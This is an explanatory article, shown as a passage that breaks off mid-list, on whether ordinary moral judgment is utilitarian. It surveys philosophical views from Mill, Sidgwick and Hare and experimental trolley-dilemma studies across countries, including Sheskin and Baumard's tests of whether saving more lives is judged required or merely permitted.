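# Is ordinary moral judgment utilitarian? Theories and experimental evidence

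## What it would mean for ordinary moral judgment to be utilitarian

Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. Jeremy Bentham gave it its classic form in the eighteenth century, John Stuart Mill defended it in the nineteenth, and philosophers still argue about whether it is true. Psychologists study whether people who have never read moral philosophy already judge right and wrong in roughly this way, mostly by giving them short stories about harm and rescue and recording what they approve of.

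Many common moral judgments plainly go against the greatest total welfare. Most people, for example, would not lower the cure rate for one group of patients in order to raise it for a larger group. Researchers disagree about what such judgments show. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* (Sheskin and Baumard, 2016) describes one view, on which researchers can treat them as "deviations from a fundamentally utilitarian psychology", caused by emotions or by rules of thumb that usually serve welfare but sometimes lead people astray. Sheskin and Baumard think instead that moral judgment is generally non-utilitarian, even in the cases that look most utilitarian. If people are fundamentally utilitarian, researchers need to explain why they refuse to kill one person to save five. If people are not, that refusal is no more surprising than their condemnation of theft, and researchers need to explain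 why they ever approve of causing a death.

### The switch and the footbridge

Much of the evidence comes from two stories about a runaway trolley, or tram. In Sheskin and Baumard's version of the switch case, the trolley is heading for a fork. Five workmen stand on the track it is about to take, and one stands on the other. John, who is next to a switch, can divert it onto the track with one workman. In the footbridge case, a big man is standing on a bridge over the track, and the only way to save the five is to push him off, so that his body stops the trolley and he dies. Caviola and Greene report in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* that most people approve of killing one to save five in the switch case but disapprove of it in the footbridge case.

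Psychologists call such stories sacrificial dilemmas when harming one or a few people would prevent greater harm to others. A response is utilitarian if it picks the option with the most total welfare, whatever thinking produced it. Deontological thinking gives duties, rights or prohibitions a weight that doesn't depend on the total welfare an act produces. For example, someone might hold that pushing the man would violate his rights even though four more people would live.

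An act is forbidden if it is wrong to do, permitted if it is not wrong to do, and required if it is wrong not to do. Someone who thinks John must throw the switch will also say that he may, so answering "yes" when asked whether it is acceptable doesn't show whether they think it is required or merely permitted. Sheskin and Baumard point out that earlier researchers had typically asked only whether the act was appropriate or permissible.

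### The parts of the theory and their predictions

A person can agree with utilitarians on one point and disagree on another, so a test has to separate the theory's components. Caviola and Greene divide it into four, but a slightly finer division into five makes the predictions easier to state.

Utilitarianism holds that only welfare matters in the end. If ordinary moral judgment were utilitarian, people would give two acts the same verdict whenever the acts had the same effects on everyone's welfare, even if one of them broke a promise or let a guilty person escape deserved punishment. This is hard to test because promises and punishments still matter to a utilitarian through their effects, and a respondent who condemns a broken promise may be thinking of the resulting loss of trust. Experimenters have to specify the effects in the story and hope that respondents believe them.

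Utilitarians also add up welfare across people. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), defined the greatest happiness as the greatest possible surplus of pleasure over pain, with each amount of pain cancelling an equal amount of pleasure. It therefore makes no difference in itself who gets the welfare. A respondent who sums welfare will prefer a gain of three units for someone already happy to a gain of two for someone miserable. She may still favour equal incomes, since an extra pound usually adds more to a poor person's welfare than to a rich person's. Her preference for equality is evidence against summing only if the story makes clear that equality lowers total welfare.

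Utilitarianism counts everyone's welfare equally, including the respondent's own. If her judgment were utilitarian, a respondent who approves of diverting a trolley away from five strangers and toward one would still approve if that one person were her daughter. The standard trolley cases cannot test this, because everyone in them is a stranger and the respondent gives up nothing.

Then there is the demand to do the best one can. For a utilitarian, any option that produces less welfare than another available option is wrong. An act can be permitted without being required only when it ties with another for first place. Sheskin and Baumard built their experiments on this point, varying the number of people on each track. With all other effects equal, a utilitarian must give these verdicts:

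| Case | Throwing the switch or pushing | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Switch: five ahead, one on the side track | Required | Forbidden |
| Footbridge: five ahead, one man on the bridge | Required | Forbidden |
| Five ahead, nobody on the side track | Required | Forbidden |
| One ahead, one on the side track | Permitted | Permitted |
| One ahead, five on the side track | Forbidden | Required |

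Most of their respondents called the five-for-one diversion acceptable but not required, and the one-for-one diversion unacceptable.

The last part concerns the distinction between causing a harm by acting and allowing it by not acting. Utilitarians give this distinction no weight in itself. If one death is better than five, it should not matter which track the trolley was on to begin with. Caviola and Greene give the example of a tennis player who recommends poisonous food to his opponent and another who knowingly lets his opponent eat it. People judge the one who recommended the food to be morally worse. This is weaker evidence against utilitarian judgment than it looks, because a utilitarian could well think him the more dangerous character. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), held that a motive has nothing to do with the morality of an action, though much to do with the worth of the person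 who acts. To test whether moral judgment is utilitarian, researchers therefore have to ask people about the act rather than the person.

Not every utilitarian accepts all five parts in this strict form. Mill wrote that actions are "right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness", which suggests degrees of rightness more than a line between required and forbidden. Sheskin and Baumard take this formula to imply that acts with equal results are equally right, but concede that modified versions could add a tie-breaker. Some later utilitarians require only a good enough outcome, or obedience to the rules that would do the most good if widely followed. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) still measure people against the strict version, arguing that most of the others are attempts to bring the theory closer to common sense. This seems the right choice for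 a test, because we would learn little about how people think by finding that their judgments match a theory adjusted to fit them.

Kahane and colleagues also treat being utilitarian as a matter of degree. They expect few if any non-philosophers to be full utilitarians, and ask how far a person leans that way and in which respects. The two respects they distinguish are impartial beneficence, which is equal concern for everyone's welfare even when it requires a large personal sacrifice, and instrumental harm, which is the willingness to accept harming some people as a means to a greater good.

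### Three claims that people run together

The statement that ordinary morality is "really" utilitarian can mean at least three things:

- Utilitarianism is the standard by which to score people's judgments (the scoring claim).
- The mind works out total welfare and judges accordingly (the computing claim).
- Moral rules exist because they tended to promote welfare (the origin claim).

The scoring claim is an ethical claim, and no survey can establish it. Caviola and Greene, who are sympathetic to utilitarianism, say that the science of morality cannot show the theory to be correct, though they think the science can cast doubt on some intuitive arguments against it. People often make the scoring claim implicitly when they call a moral judgment a "bias". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* defines a cognitive bias as a systematic defect in which some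 feature influences thinking "in a way that it should not", so calling a moral judgment biased requires an ethical view about what should influence it.

Researchers can sometimes call a moral judgment a bias without assuming much about morality. In a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Respondents preferred the certain option by three to one. When the experimenters described the same option as 400 people dying, the preference almost exactly reversed. Because the two descriptions are of the same choice, at least one of those groups has gone wrong, whatever the true moral theory is. Researchers assume more when they speak of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal or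 greater harm that results from not acting. To call that a bias, they must already hold that the difference between acting and not acting is morally irrelevant, which most deontologists deny.

The computing claim is about what goes on in people's heads. Sidgwick described the full calculation as comparing all the pleasures and pains that one can foresee as probable results of each alternative. Nobody does this in the seconds it takes to answer a questionnaire. A more plausible version is that people make a rough estimate, perhaps without noticing. People do simple sums unconsciously, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and the sums are no less rational for that. So the claim could be true even if respondents don't report adding anything up. Verdicts that change with the number of lives or the odds of rescue, and with nothing else, would be better evidence than such reports.

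The origin claim is about history, and it can be true even if the computing claim is false. Suppose a woman keeps her promises simply because she made them. She has agreed to drive a neighbour to the station, and that morning a slightly more useful way to spend the hour turns up. She drives the neighbour anyway, without comparing the two. People can make plans around someone like her, and a town full of such people does better than a town without them. Suppose also that parents there teach the rule because they have seen it work, and that other towns copy it for the same reason. The rule then exists because it promoted welfare, even though her mind has not estimated anyone's welfare. To distinguish her from someone who computes welfare, an observer needs a case where breaking the promise would do a little more good and nobody would ever find out, because only the person who computes welfare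 would break it. The scoring claim concerns whether she is mistaken to keep it, which can't be settled by studying her psychology or the town's history.

Sidgwick had already drawn much the same distinction. He wrote that a theory tracing moral sentiments to experiences of pleasure and pain cannot by itself prove utilitarianism, because an opponent could accept the whole history and still hold that the sentiments now have their own authority.

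### Mill, Sidgwick and Hare

The idea that common morality is an unacknowledged utilitarianism is much older than the experiments. In the opening chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill attributes whatever consistency moral beliefs have mainly to "the tacit influence of a standard not recognised". He argues that people have learned over the whole of human history which actions tend to make people happy or unhappy, and that the resulting beliefs have been passed down as "the rules of morality for the multitude". People can rely on these rules without working out the consequences of each action, just as sailors rely on a Nautical Almanack calculated before they go to sea. In Mill's view, they need to consult the principle of utility directly only when the rules conflict. He thought philosophers could improve many of the rules, so he was not claiming that common morality already maximises happiness.

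Sidgwick argued the case in far more detail in the third chapter of Book IV, where he called common-sense morality "at least unconsciously Utilitarian". His argument was cumulative. He argued that considerations of happiness support both the usual moral rules and their usual exceptions, that they settle cases the rules leave vague, and that people turn to them when two duties conflict. When people disagree about how to read a rule, each side defends its reading as the more useful one, even if both say the rule is self-evident. Sidgwick thought the differences between moral codes also supported his view. He observed that people expect more courage of a soldier than of a priest and less candour of a diplomat than of most others, and he took from the philosopher Dugald Stewart the example of South Sea islanders who thought theft a minor offence because they needed little labour to stay alive.

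Sidgwick's argument does not support the computing claim, because he did not say that people arrive at their moral views by reckoning consequences. He thought that the further back one looks in history, the less clearly people connect their rules with general happiness. Aristotle, for example, confined courage to the dangers of war. A modern reader can see why that kind of courage was so useful to a Greek city, but this explanation was not part of Aristotle's own thinking. Sidgwick concluded that utilitarianism is "the adult and not the germinal form of Morality". He was cautious even about the origins of morality, but he did hold that moral codes had moved closer to utilitarianism as knowledge and sympathy grew.

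Sidgwick's argument has a weakness as evidence about psychology, because it is hard to think of a moral rule that would count against it. When a common judgment fails to promote happiness, he explains it as a useful sentiment that people have exaggerated, extended by a bad analogy, or kept after it stopped being useful. He also lists the greater stress on chastity in women than in men among the differences that match utility, "real or apparent", but a Victorian could perhaps have found an apparent utility in almost any custom of his time.

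In *Moral Conflicts*, the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare (1978) explains how rules relate to welfare by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles instilled by their upbringing, and feel bad when they break them. At the critical level, they consider a case in full detail and look for the judgment that is best overall for everyone affected, as a utilitarian would. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no weaknesses, who needs only critical thinking, and a "prole" who is incapable of it. Real people are a mixture of the two. They need intuitive principles because they are short of time and information, and because they are good at persuading themselves that a convenient lie does no harm. They should use critical thinking to choose principles that suit the situations they actually meet. For example, if seat belts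 reduce injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 per cent, the sensible rule is to wear one.

This gives utilitarians a reply to cases like the footbridge. Bernard Williams had described a man who can save nineteen innocent people by shooting a twentieth. Hare replied that of course everyone has qualms about this, because they have rightly learned to condemn killing the innocent, and there are good utilitarian reasons for bringing people up that way. He expected the feeling to persist even when someone firmly decides to break the rule. A man who smuggles a refugee through the Berlin Wall, for example, will feel guilty as he lies to the guards, although he is sure that he ought to lie. Williams objected that nobody can sincerely hold such convictions and also regard them as mere devices for producing good outcomes. Hare answered, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia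 of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, that a commander in battle can think about tactics and victory at the same time.

Either way, Hare's reply limits what trolley data can show. If a utilitarian upbringing produces people who refuse to push the man, their refusal is not evidence against utilitarianism as a standard. Nor is it evidence that they are confused utilitarians, since people brought up on plain prohibitions would also refuse. Joshua Greene's dual-process theory makes a similar division, but in a form that experiments can test. It traces deontological responses mainly to automatic emotion and utilitarian ones to controlled reasoning.

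### Why the same answer can come from different thinking

Sidgwick reports that Adam Smith, writing in the eighteenth century, agreed with David Hume that the qualities people approve of are the useful or agreeable ones, but denied that recognizing their usefulness is the first or main source of the approval. They disagreed about what produces a pattern of judgments they both accepted.

The switch case has the same difficulty, because respondents can give the utilitarian response for different reasons. One respondent throws the switch because five deaths are worse than one. Another follows a rule that allows diverting a danger but forbids using a person's body to stop it. A third thinks that everyone on the tracks is equally exposed, so saving the larger number treats nobody unfairly. This idea is close to contractualism, the view that what is right is what the people affected would agree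 to under suitable conditions. A fourth just minds killing less than most people do; Kahane and colleagues note that several studies have linked willingness to sacrifice the one with psychopathic traits.

The history of the trolley cases is a reason not to read too much into them. Kahane and colleagues point out that philosophers devised them to explore questions within deontology, not to separate utilitarians from their opponents. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) asked why a bystander may turn the trolley when a surgeon may not cut up one patient to save five. This is a puzzle for people who already believe both verdicts are correct, but a strict utilitarian would tell the surgeon to go ahead if the totals were the same and there were no side effects.

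An experimenter can tell the four respondents apart only by using cases on which they disagree. In the footbridge case, the respondent who counts deaths would push the man, while the one who thinks about fairness would not force someone who was safe to take the place of people in danger. The respondent who minds killing less may push too, but she has no particular reason to think that she owes a tenth of her salary to strangers abroad.

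## Judgments of trolley cases across variations and countries

Experimenters usually compare two stories that differ in only one feature. For example, the agent pulls a lever in one story and pushes someone in the other, but the same number of people live and die in both. If people approve less of the agent's action in one story, either they care about the changed feature in itself, which a utilitarian would not, or the change has altered their beliefs about the outcome.

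Some variations between dilemmas change how much welfare is at stake. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) revised 46 dilemmas from earlier research and found that judgments depended on four features: whether the agent uses personal force, whether the agent intends the harm, whether the agent benefits from it, and whether the victim would have died anyway. A utilitarian would also care about the last feature, because someone who would have died anyway loses less by being killed. Personal force and intention are better tests of whether people judge as utilitarians, since they can vary while everyone's fate stays the same.

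### Action, intention and physical contact

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, recruited volunteers through a website and analysed the judgments of 332 of them. Respondents rated each harmful act or omission on a seven-point scale that ran from "forbidden" through "permissible" to "obligatory". The stories formed 18 pairs, six for each of three features. Four stories about a runaway boxcar show how the pairing worked. In each, five people survive at the cost of one man's life:

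- Frank pushes the man off a footbridge, and his body slows the boxcar.
- Evan pulls a lever that drops the man off the footbridge, with the same result.
- Jeff could pull a lever to keep the man from falling, but lets him fall.
- Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar to a side track. The lever also happens to drop a man in front of it there.

The cases of Evan and Jeff differ only in whether the person acts. In Dennis's case, unlike Evan's, the man's death does nothing to save the five, so it is a side effect and not a means. Unlike Evan, Frank touches the man.

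| Feature | Difference in the boxcar pair (points out of 7) | Effect sizes across six pairs (*d*) | Justifications that could explain the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting, not omitting | 0.70 | 0.13 to 0.84 | 81% |
| Harm as a means, not a side effect | 0.50 | 0.15 to 0.70 | 32% |
| Physical contact | 1.07 | 0.07 to 0.62 | 60% |

The effect size *d* is the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. All 18 differences were in the predicted direction and 17 were statistically significant, but most were modest. In one pair, an agent who acted was rated only a quarter of a point worse than one who omitted to act. All three features affect people's judgments, but they rarely change the judgment of an act from clearly fine to clearly forbidden.

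Cushman and colleagues also showed people their own ratings of two stories side by side and asked them to explain the difference. Most could say that acting is worse than not acting, and respondents denied that this mattered in only 2% of explanations. Fewer than a third of explanations accounted for the distinction between means and side effects, although the respondents had just applied it. When the stories differed in physical contact, people often noticed the difference but denied that it should matter. One admitted being "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing".

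This helps somewhat in deciding whether such judgments are mistakes by people who are utilitarians at heart. People who reject a distinction once they notice it are treating their earlier judgment as an error. That describes the reaction to contact fairly well, but people were happy to defend the distinction between acting and omitting. Bartels (2008), however, in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, asked about policies that either harm a resource to prevent greater harm or let the greater harm happen. When people evaluated both options together, total harm affected their approval and the distinction between doing and allowing did not. Perhaps people hold on to that distinction more firmly when the victims are human.

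### The same cases in other countries

For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 people through a popular website, with at least 200 in each country. Every participant saw three cases in random order and chose what a man in blue should do. The cases were the switch, the footbridge and a loop, in which the side track curves back toward the five people. If the man diverts the boxcar onto the loop, it will kill the one person standing there, whose body will stop it before it reaches the five.

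On average across countries, 81% of people chose the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The gap between switch and loop was small, with an effect size (Cohen's *h*) of about 0.10, and fairly uniform across countries. The gap between loop and footbridge was twice as large and varied more from country to country.

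The footbridge figure is high compared with earlier studies, in which most people disapproved of pushing. The sample may be part of the reason. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of footbridge-style sacrifices has risen to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. The ranking of the three cases therefore seems more reliable than the percentages.

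A larger set of comparisons comes from Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, who repeated an American study by Joshua Greene and his co-workers with 27,502 people in 45 countries. Each person read one version of the trolley story and a parallel story about a speedboat, and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). To test personal force, the researchers compared knocking a man off the footbridge with a pole and dropping him by means of a switch. His body stops the trolley either way. To test intention, they compared dropping him with the ordinary switch case, where the agent also uses a switch but the death is a side effect. The trolley results, as effect sizes (*d*) in three groups of countries, were:

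| Lower approval when the agent ... | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses personal force | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| uses the death as a means | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

These are drops of 0.6 to 1.5 points on the nine-point scale. Participants rated pushing with the hands no worse than pushing with a pole, which suggests that those who rated Frank below Evan were reacting to Frank's use of muscle rather than to his touching the man.

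In Greene's original study, force and intention also reinforced each other, so that using a death as a means mattered more when the agent also used force. Bago and colleagues found clear evidence of this interaction in Western countries, where it explained about 2% of the variation in trolley ratings. In their main analysis, the evidence from Eastern and Southern countries was inconclusive. They wanted 1,800 people in each group for this test but had 323 and 690, because their rules excluded 81% of the full sample, often for already knowing about trolley problems. When they included everyone, the separate effects of force and intention remained in all three groups, though the effect of intention in Eastern countries fell to 0.17.

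Neither project reached many people without schooling or internet access. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a study in which indigenous people from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua gave fewer utilitarian responses than Canadians did.

Overall approval does vary with culture. Awad and colleagues found that people were more willing to sacrifice in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. The correlations were 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. Other research has found that people have less trust in those who endorse such sacrifices, so Awad and colleagues suggest that endorsing them is riskier where friends are hard to replace. The pattern came mostly from Asian countries, and a correlation across 23 countries is weak evidence of causation.

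*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) examined this social side directly with 94 English and 94 Chinese participants. Participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice acceptable, then rated how likely they would be to carry it out themselves. Both groups rated their own likelihood of acting lower than they estimated other people's approval. The two groups estimated similar levels of approval (*d* = 0.10, not significant), but the Chinese participants said they were less likely to act (*d* = 0.28). Overall, the Chinese participants gave lower answers than the English in the switch case (*d* = 0.31) and nearly the same answers in the footbridge case (*d* = 0.07).

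Jiang and Harvey suggest that the Chinese participants worried more about other people's disapproval, but they call this speculative. Their Chinese sample was also 13 years younger on average and included more women. If their suggestion is right, a lower score in one country may reflect more concern about how a killing would look to others, rather than a different way of counting lives.

### Mikhail's moral grammar

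People in many countries rank the cases alike, but most can't explain a distinction they are using. The legal scholar John Mikhail accounts for both facts by comparing morality with language. English speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical even if they don't know which rule it breaks. Mikhail (2017) holds that moral judgment is an unconscious computation that people can't examine by introspection, and that the capacity for it is innate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's explanation of the analogy, culture selects among the moralities that this capacity allows, much as a child's surroundings determine which language she speaks.

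In Mikhail's model, the mind turns a story into a verdict in roughly five steps:

1. It puts the acts and events in order and works out what causes what.
2. It marks the effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing a death is good.
3. It infers the agent's plan, assuming that he is aiming at the good effect. Whatever lies on the causal path to that effect is a means, and whatever branches off from the path is a side effect.
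4. It checks the plan for battery, which is harmful contact with someone who has not consented, and for homicide.
5. It forbids battery or homicide as an end or a means, and applies the principle of double effect to harm that the agent only foresees.

Philosophers discussed double effect long before psychologists did. On this principle, someone may knowingly cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, provided that the good outweighs the harm and there is no better way to achieve it. He may not cause the same harm as a means. A pilot may therefore bomb a weapons factory knowing that some civilians nearby will die, but may not bomb civilians to frighten their government into surrender. Applied to the three cases, the steps give these verdicts:

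| Case | What saves the five | The one person's death | Verdict | Chose the sacrifice (Awad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The boxcar leaves their track | Side effect | Permitted | 81% |
| Loop | The boxcar hits him and stops | Means | Forbidden | 72% |
| Footbridge | The boxcar hits him and slows down | Means | Forbidden | 51% |

If using a death as a means makes an act forbidden, as the model implies, people should judge the loop case like the footbridge, but they judge it much more like the switch. Mikhail could reply that pushing a man is itself a battery, so the footbridge involves two batteries and the loop only one. That would explain why fewer people choose to act in the footbridge case than in the loop, but not why nearly three-quarters choose an act in the loop that is forbidden under the model. Another reply is that many people don't see the death in the loop as intended,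 and Awad and colleagues say that people find this hard to decide. But this reply requires independent evidence of how people understand the story. Otherwise, the model can be made to fit the data by classing the death as a side effect when the figure is high and as a means when it is low.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing a version of the loop in which the man's body stops the trolley with one in which a heavy object on the track would stop it and the man happens to be standing in front of the object. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman, Mikhail and colleagues (2007) tested the principle of double effect on a large online sample and found that judgments fitted the principle and differed little by gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion.

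Mikhail's model also implies that it shouldn't matter whether the victims die or are only injured, since battery and homicide are both forbidden. Jiang and Harvey included versions in which the train would cause severe injuries without lasting consequences, and the answers didn't change in either country. But this supports the model less than it seems to. Someone adding up welfare wouldn't change her answer either, since five injuries outweigh one just as five deaths outweigh one.

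Critics accept the pattern of judgments but doubt that a special moral faculty produces it. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between action and omission and between means and side effect also affect people's nonmoral representations of events, and that the distinctions influence moral judgment through these representations. On this view, people judge the cases using their general understanding of causes and intentions. Worldwide agreement also does not show that a rule is innate, since parents everywhere have good reason to teach children not to hit people.

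The condition in Mikhail's model that the good must outweigh the harm may matter most for the question of utilitarianism. Because of this condition, double effect would not permit diverting a trolley from one person toward five. So even in this non-utilitarian theory, the mind must compare outcomes at some point.

### Rules that people can break for good reasons

In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, Nichols and Mallon (2006) argued that explanations based on emotion, such as Greene's account of the footbridge response, neglect the role of rules. To test this, they wrote dilemmas designed to arouse little emotion, about children whose mother has forbidden them to break any teacups. One child diverts a toy train from five cups toward one. Another throws a cup at a toy truck to stop it from running over five others. Respondents still distinguished between the two children much as people distinguish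 between the switch and footbridge cases.

In a further experiment, respondents distinguished between whether an act breaks a moral rule and whether it is wrong, all things considered. Someone can therefore think that pushing the man breaks the rule against killing but that the agent should still push him. Nichols and Mallon propose that the overall judgment draws on rules, emotional responses and an assessment of costs and benefits. Their proposal accounts better than a strict prohibition for the 51% who would push, but its predictions are less definite because it doesn't specify how much each factor counts.

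People who respect a rule against lying can also differ in what they want. One might want as few lies told as possible, and so tell one lie to prevent five. Another might refuse to lie, however many lies other people tell. Lopez and colleagues (2009) studied this difference experimentally with choices in which someone can break a rule to prevent more violations of it. A respondent who approves of the single lie is trying to minimise something bad, as a utilitarian would, but that doesn't make her a utilitarian, because she is counting lies rather than welfare. The footbridge case can't be used to tell these attitudes apart, because the trolley is running away by accident and pushing the man wouldn't prevent any murders.

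### What the comparisons can refute

Simple arithmetic shows how far these experiments reach. Suppose that a person's approval of a sacrifice equals *a* times the net number of lives saved, minus *b* if the death is a means, minus *c* if the agent uses personal force. The net number is four in all three cases, so approval is:

- 4*a* for the switch
- 4*a* − *b* for the loop
- 4*a* − *b* − *c* for the footbridge

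For someone who judges only by welfare, *b* and *c* are both zero. The experiments rule that out for most populations tested, unless the changed features also change what people expect to happen. If we treat Awad's percentages as a rough measure of approval, *b* is about 9 points and *c* about 21.

But subtracting one case from another cancels the 4*a*, so experiments that hold the number of lives fixed show only how much the other features matter. To estimate *a*, experimenters have to vary the number of lives. *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* reports that people were more willing to act when more lives were at stake, in the footbridge case as well as the switch case. These results are therefore consistent with a theory on which people weigh up welfare and also respond to other things.

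The formula also assumes that *a* stays the same from case to case, which may be false. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* points out that if an agent uses force, approval could be lower because people object more strongly to the harm, are less drawn to the benefit, or both. A single rating can't distinguish between these explanations. Guglielmo (2015) also argues in *Moral judgment as information processing* that knowing which information affects a judgment does not show whether intuition or deliberation produced it.

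The two sides therefore differ more in how they describe moral judgment than in what they predict. One side can call *b* and *c* biases that distort a calculation of welfare, while the other can call them moral principles and treat the concern for numbers as one more principle. To make progress, they need cases where only the concern for numbers should affect judgments, or evidence about which terms people still endorse when they notice their influence.

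### Doubts about whether the sacrifice would work

Defenders of the calculating view can also deny that respondents see the outcomes as equal. Pulling a switch is a reliable way to divert a trolley, but stopping one with a human body seems implausible. Perhaps people refuse to push because they expect the push to fail, leaving six people dead instead of five.

A utilitarian would need quite serious doubts to refuse on this ground. Suppose the man will certainly die if pushed, the five will be killed with probability *q* if nobody acts, and his body would stop the trolley with probability *p*. Pushing then saves 5*pq* lives on average and kills one person, so a utilitarian should push whenever *pq* is greater than one-fifth. If she thinks both chances are 50%, she should still push, since 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 is 1.25. If she thinks both are 40%, the result is 0.8 and she should refuse, although she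 could still throw the switch if she trusts it to work.

The objection is strongest against the comparisons that test intention, because the agent who uses a man's death as a means relies on his body to stop the trolley, while the agent at the ordinary switch does not. It is much weaker against Bago's test of personal force. There, the plan depends on the man's body whether the agent uses a pole or a switch, yet people approved less of using the pole. They might also have feared that the man would dodge the pole, but that is a smaller concern. Bago and colleagues also note that Greene's team got the same results when it left out the participants who could not suspend their disbelief.

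Some of Cushman and colleagues' respondents expressed these doubts when explaining their judgments. They said they had pressed the wrong button, or assumed that a harm would not occur when the story said it would. People gave such explanations for 9% of the paired judgments about intention but only 5% of those about action, even though some stories appeared in both kinds of pair. The researchers concluded that at least some people were making up reasons after the fact. But sincere doubts might have produced the same difference. Evan needs the man's body to slow the boxcar and Dennis does not, so someone who doubts that a body would slow it can give that as her reason for rating Evan lower than Dennis. The same doubt can't explain why she rated Evan below Jeff, because both need the body.

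Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, varied how much 334 French psychology students knew about the situation. In half of the conditions, the students read a full story, which stressed that the sacrifice was the only way to save the five and spelled out who would live and die. In the other half, they saw only the bare questions. The story made no difference to how appropriate they thought the sacrifice was, but it made them more willing to carry it out, partly because the plan seemed more plausible. All three dilemmas involved killing at close quarters, so the experiment doesn't show whether doubt widens the gap between the footbridge and the switch. It does suggest that doubt influences what people say they would do more than what they think is right, which is what Cushman's and Bago's respondents were judging.

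## Tests of whether saving more lives is required or only permitted

Utilitarians think John must throw the switch, but researchers had typically asked only whether he may. Joshua Greene's team, for example, asked whether hitting the switch was "appropriate", and Mikhail asked whether it was "permissible to push the button". The psychologist Tania Lombrozo came closer to testing whether switching is required by asking whether someone who fails to switch the train should be punished, but she didn't report the answers.

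### Five variations on the switch case

To fill this gap, Sheskin and Baumard ran five experiments, each with 100 people in the United States recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Nobody took part in more than one experiment. Software randomly assigned each person to one of two conditions, and each person answered one yes-or-no question. Sheskin and Baumard kept the sample size fixed and excluded no one, so they could not have improved their results by recruiting until a difference appeared or by dropping unfavorable answers.

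| Experiment | On the trolley's track | On the side track | Is it morally ... to throw the switch? | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five people | One person | acceptable | 70% |
| 1 | Five people | One person | required | 36% |
| 2 | Five people | One person | required | 36% |
| 2 | Five people | Nobody | required | 92% |
| 3 | Five people | One person | acceptable | 72% |
| 3 | One person | One person | acceptable | 28% |
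| 4 | One person | One person | acceptable | 22% |
| 4 | One painting | One painting | acceptable | 60% |
| 5 | One person | Five people | acceptable | 18% |
| 5 | One person | Five people | required | 14% |

The first experiment tested the utilitarian demand to do the best one can, which makes an act optional only when it ties with another. Participants were asked whether throwing the switch is permitted and whether it is required. A strict utilitarian who doubts that the switch works, or worries about how John will feel afterwards, may decide against throwing it, but would then answer "no" to both questions. If participants were strict utilitarians, the percentages answering "yes" to each question should therefore be almost the same, whatever they believed about side effects, but they differed by 34 points.

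Some respondents might say that John may throw the switch but doesn't have to because they think nothing is ever morally required, a view Sheskin and Baumard call moral nihilism. The second experiment rules this out as a general explanation. When the side track was empty, 92% said that John was required to throw the switch to save five strangers, but most no longer said so when throwing it would kill someone.

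The third experiment tested the utilitarian view that John may either divert the trolley or not if one person will die either way. Only 28% of participants thought it acceptable for him to divert it from one person to another.

To check whether people simply dislike interfering with events when nothing is gained, Sheskin and Baumard replaced the people with paintings that someone had accidentally dropped on the way to a museum. Now 60% found the diversion acceptable, compared with 22% in the version with people. A general dislike of interference can't explain that difference, but it could account for up to half of the objection to the one-for-one diversion, since 40% objected to swapping paintings and 78% to swapping people. Even with paintings, the 60% is not reliably different from an even split, whereas nearly all utilitarians would have accepted the diversion. The comparison is imperfect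 because John might prefer one painting to the other for innocent reasons, but respondents may wonder what reason he could have for choosing which stranger dies.

In the fifth experiment, 82% of people objected to diverting the trolley from one person toward five, as almost every theory predicts. Sheskin and Baumard ran this experiment to compare it with the first, in which 64% said that John was not required to throw the switch. That answer implies that he may let five people die when he could have limited the deaths to one, yet most people in the fifth experiment said that he may not cause the same outcome by throwing the switch. A utilitarian would judge both choices the same way, so respondents were distinguishing between doing and allowing.

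In the fifth experiment, 14% of participants said that John was required to kill five people instead of letting one die. It is hard to think of a moral view that implies this, so the figure gives some idea of how many answers were careless. Some answers in the other conditions are probably mistakes too.

Sheskin and Baumard suggest that people favour saving lives only as far as fairness allows, or only where acting wouldn't bring other people's condemnation.

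### How many people hold each view

Sheskin and Baumard conclude that the majority of people judge the five-for-one diversion to be acceptable but not required. Their figures don't quite support this, because nobody answered both questions. Across the experiments, 71% of those who were asked said that it was acceptable and 36% of a different group said that it was required. Suppose that everyone who thinks it required also thinks it acceptable. Then the population divides into three groups of similar size:

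- 36% think that John must throw the switch.
- 35% think that he may throw it but doesn't have to.
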